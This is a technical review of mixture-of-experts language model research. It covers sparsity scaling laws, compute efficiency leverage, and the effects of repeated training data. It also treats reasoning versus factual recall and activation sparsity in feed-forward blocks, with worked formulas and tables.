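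The second added term has the opposite effect. Its fitted exponents, $\delta$ and $\gamma$, are both almost exactly 0.16, so the term is close to 17.3 divided by ((1 − S)N)^0.16. Since (1 − S)N is roughly the number of active parameters, this is a penalty for having few of them.

The table shows what the formula predicts when idle experts are added to a model with 500 million active parameters and 33 billion training tokens. It uses the published coefficients and treats the expert ratio as if it were the activation ratio.

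| | Dense | 10% active | 2% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 0.5 billion | 5 billion | 25 billion |
| Total-size term | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Data term | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Sparsity term | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Active-parameter term | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Constant | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Predicted loss | 2.59 | 2.37 | 2.28 |

All three models take the same compute to train. The first tenfold increase in total size lowers the loss by 0.23, and a further fivefold increase lowers it by 0.09. In this formula, adding idle experts never raises the loss, but the benefit shrinks as more are added, and no number of them would bring this model's loss much below 2.0.

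Abnar and colleagues tested their formula on the runs at 98% sparsity, which they had left out of the fit. The formula explained 99% of the variation in the runs it was fitted to but only 68% in the held-out ones, and its typical error rose from about 0.02 to about 0.08. An error of 0.08 is nearly as large as the whole predicted gain from going from 10% to 2% active. The direction of the effect is better supported, because separate fits at each level of sparsity also show loss falling throughout as the active fraction shrinks. The size of the gain is much less certain at the expert ratios that the largest current models use, such as Kimi K3's 2%.

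The picture changes if something caps the total size, such as memory. Then fewer active experts means fewer active parameters, and the best ratio lies somewhere in between. For models of up to about 500 million total parameters, dense was best on most budgets. Larger models did better sparse. A bigger budget at the same total size shifted the optimum back towards dense, presumably because a small model that has already trained on plenty of text gains more from extra arithmetic per token than from extra tokens. (One summary in the paper gives the opposite direction for budgets, but its figures and appendix agree on this one.)

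*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits the same kind of formula to new runs at five compute budgets, with a slightly different definition of sparsity. Again, sparser models have more total parameters, fewer active ones and lower loss. The paper counts the costs of running a cluster separately from FLOPs.

### How much dense compute is an MoE worth?

A difference of 0.1 in loss means little to most people. Tian and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Ant Group, convert it into compute. They define efficiency leverage as

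$$EL = \frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{MoE}}},$$

the compute a dense model needs to reach some loss, divided by the compute the MoE needs to reach the same loss. If the dense model takes 3.6 × 10²² FLOPs and the MoE takes 5 × 10²¹, the leverage is 7.2.

They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. Before comparing them, they searched for the best learning rate and batch size (the number of tokens processed between updates) at each budget, because MoEs trained better with larger batches. This makes sense because each expert learns from only part of a batch. They also trained each model on over three times the compute-optimal number of tokens, because developers usually train past the optimum to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

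The main experiment fixed the number and size of the experts that run for each token and varied only the pool they were chosen from, from 2 experts to 256. The expert ratio ranged from 100%, which is a dense model, down to 0.8%, with no change in the arithmetic per token. At every compute budget, from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the lowest ratio gave the lowest loss. Loss never began to rise as the ratio fell, so the experiment does not show where, if anywhere, it would.

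Their formula for leverage is

$$EL = \hat{A}^{\,a + d \log C + \beta \log G + \gamma (\log G)^2}.$$

$\hat{A}$ is, with their fitted values, the expert ratio plus 0.016. $C$ is the training budget. $G$ measures how small the experts are: it is twice the length of a token's vector divided by the width of one expert, and values of 8 to 12 worked best. For a ratio of 3.1%, $G$ = 12 and a budget of 10²² FLOPs, the base is 0.047 and the exponent is −0.65, which gives 7.2. (This takes the logarithm of $C$ to base 10 and that of $G$ to base 2, which reproduces the published prediction of "over 7".)

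The 0.016 limits what sparsity can achieve. Doubling the number of experts halves the ratio from 3.1% and raises the leverage by 29%, from 7.2 to 9.4. Doubling it again raises the leverage by only 20%, to 11.2, and each doubling adds more parameters to store than the last.

Leverage also grows with the budget. The same model design has a leverage of only 5.1 at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. This growth and Abnar and colleagues' finding that the slope of loss against sparsity hardly changed with the budget can both hold, because a dense model's loss falls more slowly as compute grows. Closing the same gap in loss therefore takes a larger multiple of compute at larger budgets.

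Tian and colleagues tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion parameters and activates 0.85 billion of them, using 12 of its 384 routed experts plus one shared expert. The other model is dense and has 6.1 billion parameters, so it needed about seven times as much compute.

The dense model learned faster at first, but the MoE gradually caught up, and by the last 100 billion tokens their losses differed by about 0.01. The paper is inconsistent about which model was ahead. Its introduction gives the MoE the lower final loss, while its detailed results describe the MoE as nearly matching the dense model. If the dense model was ahead by 0.01, the true leverage is a bit below 7. It would be about 6.5 under Abnar and colleagues' formula, in which a 0.01 difference in loss corresponds to roughly a tenth of a 6-billion-parameter dense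 model's size. This conversion is rough because the two studies used different training text, but the conclusion holds whichever model was ahead.

The MoE averaged 45.5 across the benchmarks and the dense model 44.0. It is fair to call this about equal rather than a win for the MoE, because results on single tests vary widely. Equal quality is still striking, since the MoE used a seventh of the compute. The MoE was 16 points ahead on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, and 12 behind on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The HumanEval-Plus result is also odd, because that test adds stricter checks to the problems in HumanEval, yet the MoE scored 51.8 on it and only 35.4 on the original.

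According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, Moonshot AI also reported gains from higher sparsity at a fixed number of active parameters when it designed Kimi K2, an earlier model than K3. Kimi K2 activates 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters (3.1%) and picks 8 of 384 experts. This is a developer's account of its own design, but it shows that at least one company acted on the trend in a trillion-parameter model.

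### Dividing the compute between experts and attention

A developer has to divide the compute per token between attention and the experts, and the best split might depend on how sparse the model is. If it does, an experiment that keeps the split fixed understates the quality that some active fractions can reach.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, varied the ratio $r$ of expert FLOPs to attention FLOPs while holding the compute per token constant. At each budget the loss had a clear minimum, and the best ratio followed a power law:

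$$r^* = \alpha_r C^{\beta_r}, \qquad \alpha_r = 6.7 \times 10^{-5}\,(1-S)^{-1.23}, \qquad \beta_r = 0.24\,(1-S)^{0.21}$$

With a quarter of the experts active and a budget of 10²² FLOPs, $r^*$ is about 3.3, so the experts should get 3.3 times as much compute as attention. With 5% active, it is about 1.7. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, $r^*$ is about 1.4 with a quarter active and about 1.0 with 5% active. The best ratio therefore rises with the budget, but it rises less in sparser models. According to the researchers, this is because extra arithmetic in the experts soon stops adding anything new when only a few of them run.

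The paper labels $C$ in one place as compute per token, but only total training compute gives sensible ratios. A second formula, which predicts loss from the split, has a fitted minimum loss of 13.7. A model that guessed at random among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so the 13.7 is probably a misprint or uses a different scale.

Tian and colleagues found that performance barely changed when attention took anywhere from 20% to 50% of the compute ($r$ from 4 down to 1). All four optimal ratios above fall within that range, allowing for rounding, so a fixed split probably hasn't distorted the comparisons between active fractions much.

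### When the text runs out

The advantage of sparse models depends partly on having enough new text. At a given compute budget, the best MoE trains on more tokens than the best dense model, and the formulas assume that all of those tokens are new. But developers are running short of new text and often train on the same documents several times.

In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how repeating training data affects MoEs. They trained dense models and MoEs with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters. The largest MoE had 8.5 billion parameters in total. Every model got 20 tokens per active parameter, so dense and sparse models of the same active size used about the same compute. They varied how many of those tokens were unique. At a repetition rate of 1, a model with 80 million active parameters trained once on 1.6 billion tokens, while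 at a rate of 32 it trained on the same 50 million tokens 32 times.

Up to about eight repetitions did little harm to dense models, but MoEs began to get worse at four. The MoEs still performed better than the dense models at 16 repetitions but much worse at 32. The table gives the loss at both ends of the repetition range for the smallest scale, averaged over five random seeds, with an MoE that runs 4 of 64 experts.

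| Model | Loss on new web text, 1 pass | Loss on new web text, 32 passes | Training loss, 1 pass | Training loss, 32 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4.86 | 5.27 | 4.57 | 4.27 |
| Mixture of experts | 4.53 | 6.04 | 4.26 | 3.17 |

The MoE went from 0.33 better to 0.77 worse. The spread between seeds was at most 0.02, so chance can't explain the change. The MoE got worse because it memorised its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. The last two columns show that its loss on the training text fell by more than a point while its loss on new text rose by 1.5.

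The damage depended on total rather than active parameters. For a dense model with 194 million parameters, it fell between that of two MoEs with 158 million and 244 million total parameters, although both MoEs had only 80 million active. Parameters that are inactive for a token require no arithmetic, but they still add capacity to memorise.

The pattern held for web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles taken separately. It also held when the researchers quadrupled the training tokens per active parameter. Four times as much unique text at the same repetition rate didn't noticeably help, which is a little surprising if the problem is simply too little unique text per parameter.

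Jha and colleagues looked inside the models for the cause of the overfitting. Routers settled early, and by the end of training more than 95% of tokens kept the same first-choice expert from one saved version of the model to the next. Each expert therefore trains repeatedly on roughly the same slice of an already small body of text. But settled routing is probably not the main cause, because dropout, which zeroes random parts of the network's output during training, greatly reduced the overfitting without making the routing any less settled. Dropout did make the model less dependent on each single expert.

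With strong enough dropout or similar masking, MoEs again beat dense models, even when the training text is repeated 64 times. However, this masking raises the loss when the text is fresh, and no remedy matched the results of training on unique text. Repeated academic papers also did less harm when unrepeated web pages made up much of the training text, but adding fresh text didn't help with repeated code.

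The models in this study are small and have high losses, and developers normally make far fewer than thirty-two passes over their main text. Jha and colleagues cite GPT-3, which went through its Wikipedia text 3.4 times and most of its web text less than once. The MoEs were still clearly ahead in that range. The result matters most where text is scarce, as in a specialised field or a language with little written material, because a developer might well repeat that data ten or twenty times.

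### Equal total parameters

Two recent studies seem to disagree on whether an MoE can beat a dense model with the same total number of parameters, the comparison that matters when memory is the limit.

In *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, Wael (2026) trained three models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, using a single consumer graphics card. The mixture-of-experts (MoE) model ran two of the four experts in each layer.

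| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, matched on active parameters | 14.9 million | 14.9 million | 1.655 |
| Mixture of experts | 21.1 million | 14.8 million | 1.579 |
| Dense, matched on total parameters | 21.1 million | 21.1 million | 1.561 |

The MoE beat the smaller dense model by 0.076 and lost to the larger one by 0.018. The ranking was the same for all three random seeds. During training, the MoE's lead over the smaller model grew, and its deficit against the larger one shrank but did not disappear.

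At this size, the table that stores a vector for each vocabulary entry takes up a large share of every model, with 7.7 million parameters in the MoE and 11.5 million in the larger dense model. That leaves 13.4 million parameters in the MoE's layers and only 9.5 million in the larger dense model's. Matching the models on total parameters therefore favored the MoE, if anything, because it had more parameters in the layers, where they matter most.

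Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, reached the opposite result with much larger models. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion, not counting the vocabulary tables. They first tuned the shapes of both the MoEs and the dense baselines. Within each size, they held total parameters and training compute constant and varied the activation ratio from 8.7% to 58%. At both sizes, the best ratio was about 20%, and MoEs near that ratio beat the dense model.

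The studies disagree because they hold different things constant. Wael gave every model the same text, so the larger dense model used about 1.4 times as much compute as the MoE. Li, Xuyang and colleagues gave every model the same compute, so a model that activates 20% of its parameters can process roughly five times as many tokens as a dense one.

The formula from Abnar and colleagues reproduces both outcomes. The table applies it to models with 2 billion total parameters, at about the compute that Li, Xuyang and colleagues used for models of that size.

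| Model | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 75 billion | 9.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.29 |
| MoE, 20% active, same tokens | 75 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.35 |
| MoE, 20% active, same compute | 375 billion | 9.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.22 |

The MoE does worse by 0.06 with the same tokens and better by 0.07 with the same compute. Arguably neither comparison is the fair one. The same-compute result matters more to a developer limited by compute rather than text, and the same-token result to one limited by text rather than compute.

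Li, Xuyang and colleagues call their comparison strictly equal because they also give both models the same amount of unique text. The MoE trains on five times as much text in total by repeating documents, and they report that it still outperforms the dense model. Jha and colleagues' results make this plausible. At a 20% activation ratio, the MoE needs about five passes over the text, slightly more than the number at which their MoEs began to suffer, but far fewer than the 32 at which they fell behind. At a 3% ratio, it would need more than 30 passes. Matching a dense model on parameters, compute and unique text together is therefore feasible for a moderately sparse MoE, but probably not for one as sparse as Kimi K3.

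Studies also disagree about the best active fraction when total size is fixed. Li, Xuyang and colleagues found that 20% was best at both model sizes they tested. They suggest that Abnar and colleagues, who found that the best fraction changes with size, used undertrained models. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. For the compute budgets that Li, Xuyang and colleagues used, Abnar and colleagues' formula gives a best fraction of about 21% for 2 billion parameters and 13% for 7 billion. At the larger size, its predicted losses for 13% and 20% differ by less than 0.01, which could easily be missed in an experiment.

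### How far the fitted range is from a trillion parameters

All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those that developers now release.

| Study | Largest training budget (FLOPs) | Largest model (total parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Wael | about 5 × 10¹⁶ | 21 million |
| Jha and colleagues | about 10²⁰ | 8.5 billion |
| Tian and colleagues, main experiment | 3 × 10²⁰ | 28 billion |
| Abnar and colleagues | 10²¹ | about 30 billion |
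| Li, Xuyang and colleagues | about 3 × 10²¹ | 7 billion |

Training a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters on an illustrative 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. That is some 12,000 times the largest budget in *Parameters vs FLOPs* and 40,000 times the largest in Tian and colleagues' main experiment. Their check with Ling-mini-beta used more compute than their main experiment, but still less than a two-thousandth of this amount.

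Kimi K3's expert ratio of 2.0% lies inside the range that Tian and colleagues tested in small models. Applying their results to Kimi K3 assumes that the pattern holds at a hundred times the size and tens of thousands of times the compute. Their formula predicts that the advantage keeps growing. For the same design, leverage rises from 7.2 at 10²² FLOPs to about 14 at 10²⁵. I am wary of the second figure, if only because it comes from extending a straight line in the exponent across four and a half orders of magnitude. Checking it directly would require a dense training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOPs that served only as a comparison.

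## Does reasoning suffer more than factual recall?

In controlled experiments, reasoning does suffer more than factual recall. Adding experts reliably improves a model's recall of facts but helps much less with problems that take several steps. In some experiments it makes the model worse at maths even while the loss keeps falling. This decline appears mainly in models with too many parameters for the amount of text they train on, so it may be weak or absent in models that train on much more text.

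Loss can hide such a decline because it is an average over all tokens. Suppose extra experts lower the loss by 0.02 on 99% of tokens and raise it by 0.5 on the other 1%, which are steps in maths solutions. The average still falls by about 0.015.

### Graphs and phone books

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) argued that experts add memory but little reasoning ability. Their theory concerns a one-layer transformer and a simple graph problem. The input lists the connections between points, and the model has to decide whether a path of exactly two steps leads from a fixed start to a fixed destination, that is, whether any point connects to both.

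Attention first gathers the list into the last token's vector, and the feed-forward block computes the answer from that vector alone. The vector must therefore carry enough information to compare the start's neighbours with the destination's, which takes about one bit per point in the graph. A vector of $m$ numbers, each stored in about $\log N$ bits for an input of length $N$, can only do this if

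$$m \gtrsim \frac{|V|}{\log N},$$

where $|V|$ is the number of points and the number of attention heads is fixed. Experts come after this bottleneck, so no number of them can recover information that the vector has lost. A dense model of width $|V|$ can solve the problem. An MoE with $K$ experts and the same total number of parameters has to be narrower by a factor of about $\sqrt{K}$, because the size of a weight matrix grows with the square of the width. With enough experts, it becomes too narrow.

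The theorem is about width, so a dense model as narrow as the MoE would also fail, while a wide enough MoE might succeed. It also covers only a single layer that answers immediately, whereas a real model has dozens of layers and can write out intermediate steps.

In theory, a model with experts can memorise as much as a dense model while using fewer active parameters. The task is to learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for $n$ random sequences. There are $2^n$ possible sets of labels, so a model that can store any of them needs on the order of $n$ parameters. But a router can divide the sequences among $K$ experts, so that each expert memorises only about $n/K$ labels. The active parameters then number roughly $n/K + Km$, where $m$ is the model's width and $Km$ is the size of the router. For a million sequences, a width of 100 and 100 experts, that is about 20,000 active parameters, compared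 with a million for a dense model, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Jelassi and colleagues then trained 12-layer models on both kinds of task. In one test, the models memorised phone books of up to 3 million random names and numbers. The largest book a model could learn depended on its total parameters, and an MoE with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. In the other test, the models had to find the shortest path between two points in new 50-point graphs. Accuracy depended on active parameters, and adding experts gave little consistent improvement.

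The pattern was similar in 20-layer models trained on 63 billion tokens of general or mathematical text. At the same total size, MoEs about matched dense models on factual questions but did worse on commonsense and maths tests. The dense models did far more arithmetic per token, so the shortfall doesn't mean that adding experts did any harm. Among models with the same perplexity, the MoEs were better at factual questions and about equal at reasoning.

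One result suggests that MoEs rely more on memory than dense models do. Above 159 million parameters, MoEs had a larger gap between their accuracy on maths problems from the training data and on new ones, although they had trained on each training problem only once.

Every MoE in the study ran two experts per token, so the number of active parameters rose only when the researchers made the model wider. They therefore couldn't separate the effect of width from the effect of computation. They also kept the amount of training text fixed and didn't test whether reinforcement learning or repeated attempts at a problem would change the result.

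### When extra experts make maths worse

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) filled several of these gaps. They trained 16-layer models with widths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048, between 8 and 256 experts per layer, and 2, 4, 8 or 16 experts running per token, though they tested fewer combinations at the largest width. Every model in the main experiment trained on the same 125 billion tokens, including 32 billion tokens of mathematical text.

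They tested recall with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. For reasoning, they used GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and GSM-Plus, which alters such problems to see whether a model can still solve them. Classing HellaSwag as a recall test is debatable, since Jelassi and colleagues count it as a reasoning test.

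With the width and the number of active experts fixed, adding experts lowered training and validation loss. Results on TriviaQA and HellaSwag also improved steadily, but results on GSM8K and GSM-Plus improved at first and then got worse. Accuracy and task loss (the model's loss on the tokens of the correct answer) both followed this pattern, so it isn't an artefact of marking answers right or wrong.

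The point at which adding experts stopped helping with maths depended on the number of active parameters. In small models, more experts helped throughout. In models with more active parameters, denser versions (those with fewer idle experts) did better, even though they had fewer parameters in total and did no more computation.

Maths accuracy peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter. For 125 billion tokens, that is about 6 billion parameters. At a width of 2,048, each expert has about 25 million parameters, so a 16-layer model with 16 experts per layer has about 7 billion parameters in total and is trained on about 18 tokens per parameter. With 128 experts per layer, it has about 52 billion parameters and is trained on only 2.4 tokens per parameter.

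The researchers tried two standard ways of improving reasoning after this first stage of training. In GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to each problem and is trained to make those that score above the group's average more likely. In majority voting, the model writes 128 solutions and gives its most common answer. Both methods raised scores, but accuracy still rose and then fell as experts were added.

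The voting result is less clear with more than 128 samples. Extra samples gradually reduced the decline in models that ran eight experts per token but deepened it in models that ran two. The reinforcement learning result held when the researchers ran GRPO on a different set of maths problems. However, when they removed GSM8K problems and imitations of them from the original training text, the decline persisted in single answers and in voting but changed somewhat after GRPO, which they leave for future work. The GRPO training was also short, with 105 updates and five solutions per problem, so it is weak evidence about models trained with reinforcement learning for far longer.

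A second set of models, trained mostly on Python code, showed the same pattern on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. This extends the result beyond maths, but repeated training data may have affected the scores. These models were trained on the code four times, and Jha and colleagues found that repetition begins to harm MoEs at about that point, especially those with more total parameters. The maths result is cleaner because the researchers drew their maths text from larger collections without repeating it.

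Factors other than sparsity can also change how well a model reasons at a given training loss. In models with 16 experts, Nakamura and colleagues found that a lower learning rate and smaller initial weights gave better maths results at the same loss. Neither had much effect on recall.

### Too little computation, or too little data?

A sparse model may reason poorly because it does too little computation per token, or because it has too little training text for its number of parameters. Nakamura and colleagues think both matter, but the two explanations lead to different predictions.

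Adding experts without using more of them per token leaves the computation per token unchanged. A shortage of computation can therefore explain why extra experts fail to improve reasoning, but not why they make it worse. The most obvious possible cause of the decline is a shortage of data. Each expert trains on only some of the tokens, so adding experts leaves fewer tokens for each. Those may be enough for an expert to store facts but not to learn a method that works on new problems.

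#### Evidence on computation

At the same training loss, and at the same number of tokens per parameter, models that ran more experts per token did better at maths. The number of experts hardly mattered if the active parameters stayed constant, so the benefit seems to come from the extra computation. Running more experts in a finished model didn't reliably help. A 128-expert model trained to use two still did best with two after voting. That is a poor test of the explanation, though, because the model had never learned to combine more than two.

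Better evidence comes from looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times to add computation without adding parameters. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) compares an ordinary MoE of 2.9 billion parameters with a looped one of 1.3 billion, trained with about the same compute. The table gives their scores on two reasoning tests (BBH and GSM8K) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and Natural Questions).

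| Model | Compute per token | BBH | GSM8K | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2.9 billion | 1.0 | 29.8 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 13.8 |
| Looped, 1 pass | 0.4 | 18.6 | 10.5 | 18.2 | 5.7 |
| Looped, 3 passes | 1.1 | 30.1 | 41.0 | 25.6 | 8.9 |
| Looped, 4 passes | 1.5 | 31.5 | 41.5 | 27.1 | 9.8 |

With three passes, the looped model does about as much arithmetic per token as the ordinary one. It nearly matches the ordinary model's reasoning scores with less than half the parameters, but it is 14 points behind on TriviaQA. Reasoning scores tracked the amount of computation much more closely than recall scores did. Both models were trained on more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the difference.

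The comparison has two flaws. The larger model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens and the looped one on about 3 trillion, which probably explains some of the difference in recall. The increase in GSM8K score from one pass to three also overstates the value of extra computation, because the looped model was trained to use several passes.

#### Evidence on data

The peak at 20 tokens per parameter supports the data explanation less strongly than it seems to. All the models in the main experiment trained on 125 billion tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter depended only on total size. The experiment shows that models with about 6 billion parameters did best at maths, but it can't show whether the best size would grow with more training text.

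This may also explain why the optimum moved towards denser models as active compute grew. If the best total size stays near 6 billion parameters, a model with 0.3 billion active should use 5% of its parameters for each input, and one with 2 billion active about a third. The shift could follow from the fixed amount of text and need not mean that larger models in general should be denser.

Nakamura and colleagues trained one model, with 16 experts of which two run, on a trillion tokens as well.

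| Training tokens | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 27.9% | 42.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| 1 trillion | 53.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 21.4% |

Maths still improved in the longer run, which used about 140 tokens per parameter, so more text doesn't necessarily do harm beyond 20. The gain was small compared with that in recall, which the researchers attribute to the extra text being mostly general web pages, because good maths text was scarce. But a single model near the optimum can't show whether the optimum moves. Testing that would require training models with the same range of expert counts on a trillion tokens of the original mixture.

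Chen and colleagues' study of looped models includes a similar test, using ordinary MoEs with 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 billion active parameters trained on between 100 and 500 billion tokens. The sparsest models had 16 times as many experts as they ran per token. Adding experts raised the average score on GSM8K and BBH at all three sizes, with no sign of the decline. At a training budget of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, sparse models with 0.3 billion active parameters beat a dense model with 1.0 billion on this average.

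A shortage of data in the earlier study could explain why its result differs from this one. The largest model in the sweep had 10.5 billion parameters, and only four of the 75 combinations of size, expert count and training text had fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. The lowest ratio was about 10, compared with 2.4 for the earlier study's model with 128 experts. Differences in the two studies' training text could also be responsible.

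This may also explain why *Mixture of Parrots* found no clear decline. Judging by its dimensions, the largest MoE in that paper had roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, so it was trained on between 15 and 23 tokens per parameter. All the other models were trained on more tokens per parameter. Extra experts had stopped helping much with reasoning, but the models may always have had enough data to keep those experts from making it worse.

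I think too little computation per token limits how much extra experts improve a model's reasoning, and too little data probably turns that small gain into a loss. The evidence for the first claim is stronger.

### How much text do the largest sparse models get?

Nakamura and colleagues warn that more training text could shift the optimum back towards sparser models, even for reasoning. The table shows how many training tokens some current models would need to reach 20 per parameter.

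| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Tokens needed (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash version | 284 | 5.7 |
| *Motif 3* | 314 | 6.3 |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Pro version | 1,600 | 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 56 |

Published token counts for earlier models indicate roughly how much training text is realistic. DeepSeek-AI trained its V3 model, with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 22 per parameter. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, or about 15 per parameter. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters on about 36 trillion, or more than 150 per parameter. These ratios are near or well above the one at which maths accuracy peaked in the small experiments, and far above the 128-expert model's 2.4. Developers who keep adding experts will need much more text to keep their ratios in this range, as the figure for Kimi K3 shows.

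The threshold may not carry over to such models, because it comes from one training mixture, about a quarter of it mathematical, and from models with at most tens of billions of parameters. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter but hardly any maths might still lack the data it needs for reasoning.

### Do strong sparse models disprove the effect?

Very sparse released models reason well, so activating only a small fraction of a network doesn't prevent reasoning. But a model can outperform other models and still be slightly worse at maths than it would have been with half the experts. The experiments compare models that have the same training text and active parameters but different numbers of experts. A developer who releases a single model provides no such comparison.

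*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model that activates 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters, about 6%. It ranks first or second among open-weight models on most of the reported tests of coding and agentic work (tasks in which a model plans and uses tools), although all but one of the compared models activate more parameters. Its main weakness is expert-level scientific reasoning, but its factual answers are also much less accurate than those of another open-weight model. A simple trade of reasoning for recall would not explain both weaknesses.

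*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* is slightly more useful here because it compares the newer model with V4-Pro on reasoning and knowledge separately. The newer model roughly matched V4-Pro on both, with at most a third as many active parameters. If computation per token were the main limit on reasoning, reasoning should have fallen behind before knowledge did, although the newer model's better training data could easily have hidden such a gap.

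Other comparisons of released models suggest that reasoning does suffer. *MobileMoE* (2026) reports that small MoEs have their largest advantage over dense models in factual knowledge and reading comprehension. *SWE-QA* (2026) tested models on questions that require connecting information from several parts of a program, and both MoE families it included did worse than dense models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 61%, below a dense Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters. Such an odd gap probably has more to do with training or the test than with sparsity, and *SWE-QA* notes that differences in training data and optimisation could explain the result equally well.

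## What is lost when a trained model is limited to fewer neurons or experts?

Without retraining, a trained model can typically skip between a quarter and a half of its neurons for each token with little loss of quality, but it breaks down well before 85%. A model retrained with the limit in place can skip 75% or more and still work acceptably, at least on short tests. Trained MoEs can also run with fewer experts than they had in training, sometimes with no measurable loss. Nearly all of these experiments compare the limited model with the unrestricted version of the same model.

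### Why most neurons are near zero

In older transformers, the nonlinear function between the two matrices of a feed-forward block was usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Skipping a neuron whose value is exactly zero doesn't change the block's output. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the values can be zero with ReLU and similar functions.

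Most current models use a gated block called SwiGLU instead, which has three matrices:

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Each neuron now has a gate value and an up value, which the block multiplies together (⊙ means entry by entry). SiLU, a smooth version of ReLU, turns 2 into 1.76 and −3 into −0.14, so strongly negative inputs come out small but almost never exactly zero. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (Park, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 55% of activation values in one expert of the MoE Qwen3.5-35B-A3B were within 0.003 of zero. Skipping a neuron with a value that small changes the output slightly. Quality suffers when many such changes add up, or when the program skips a neuron that mattered.

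### Choosing which neurons to skip

Suppose a SwiGLU block has six neurons with these values for one token:

| Neuron | Gate value (after SiLU) | Up value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 2 | −0.14 | 0.3 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −6.0 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.73 | −1.0 | −0.73 |
| 5 | −0.19 | 0.2 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.27 | 0.4 | −0.11 |

CATS (Lee et al., 2024) skips neurons whose gate values are smaller in magnitude than a threshold. To set the threshold, an engineer runs the model on sample text, records the gate values, and picks the number that would have removed the desired share of them. With a threshold of 0.2, CATS keeps neurons 1, 4 and 6 and skips the other three, for 50% neuron sparsity. It doesn't compute the skipped neurons' up values or multiply by their part of the last matrix.

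Skipping neuron 3 is a mistake because its product is the third largest, thanks to a large up value that makes up for its tiny gate value. The three neurons that CATS keeps account for 82% of the total magnitude of the products, while the best three would account for 91%. But finding the best three requires computing every neuron's gate and up values, which is two thirds of the block's arithmetic.

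TEAL (James Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts a threshold on the vector entering each matrix, including the token's own vector, so it can skip columns in all three matrices. At 75% sparsity, TEAL therefore skips about three quarters of the block's arithmetic, while CATS skips about half because it always computes the gate in full.

An earlier approach, Deja Vu (Zichang Liu and colleagues, 2023), trained small extra networks to predict from the token's vector which neurons would be active, before computing them. This worked for ReLU models, where an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, so the predictors had a clear target. SwiGLU has no such line between active and inactive neurons. The predictors also add parameters and computation.

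### Critical sparsity

How many neurons can a model do without? Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) propose a standard measure in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. Critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy:

$$S^* = \max\{S : A(S) \geq 0.99\,A(0)\},$$

where $A(S)$ is accuracy at sparsity $S$. To choose neurons, they keep the smallest set whose magnitudes add up to a fraction $p$ of the total, then vary $p$. In the six-neuron example, $p = 0.9$ keeps neurons 1, 3 and 4. The rule needs no sample text, so it can't be tuned too closely to any one kind of text.

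The table gives critical sparsity in percent, averaged over nine short tasks. The columns differ in which values the researchers set to zero.

| Model | Products, base | Gate values, base | All inputs, base | Products, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50.2 | 22.8 | 35.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 58.6 | 28.5 | 40.5 | 62.8 |
| Gemma3-12B | 69.5 | 42.1 | 52.5 | 78.8 |
| Gemma3-27B | 74.1 | 53.0 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
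| Llama3.1-8B | 51.9 | 28.0 | 39.0 | 62.0 |
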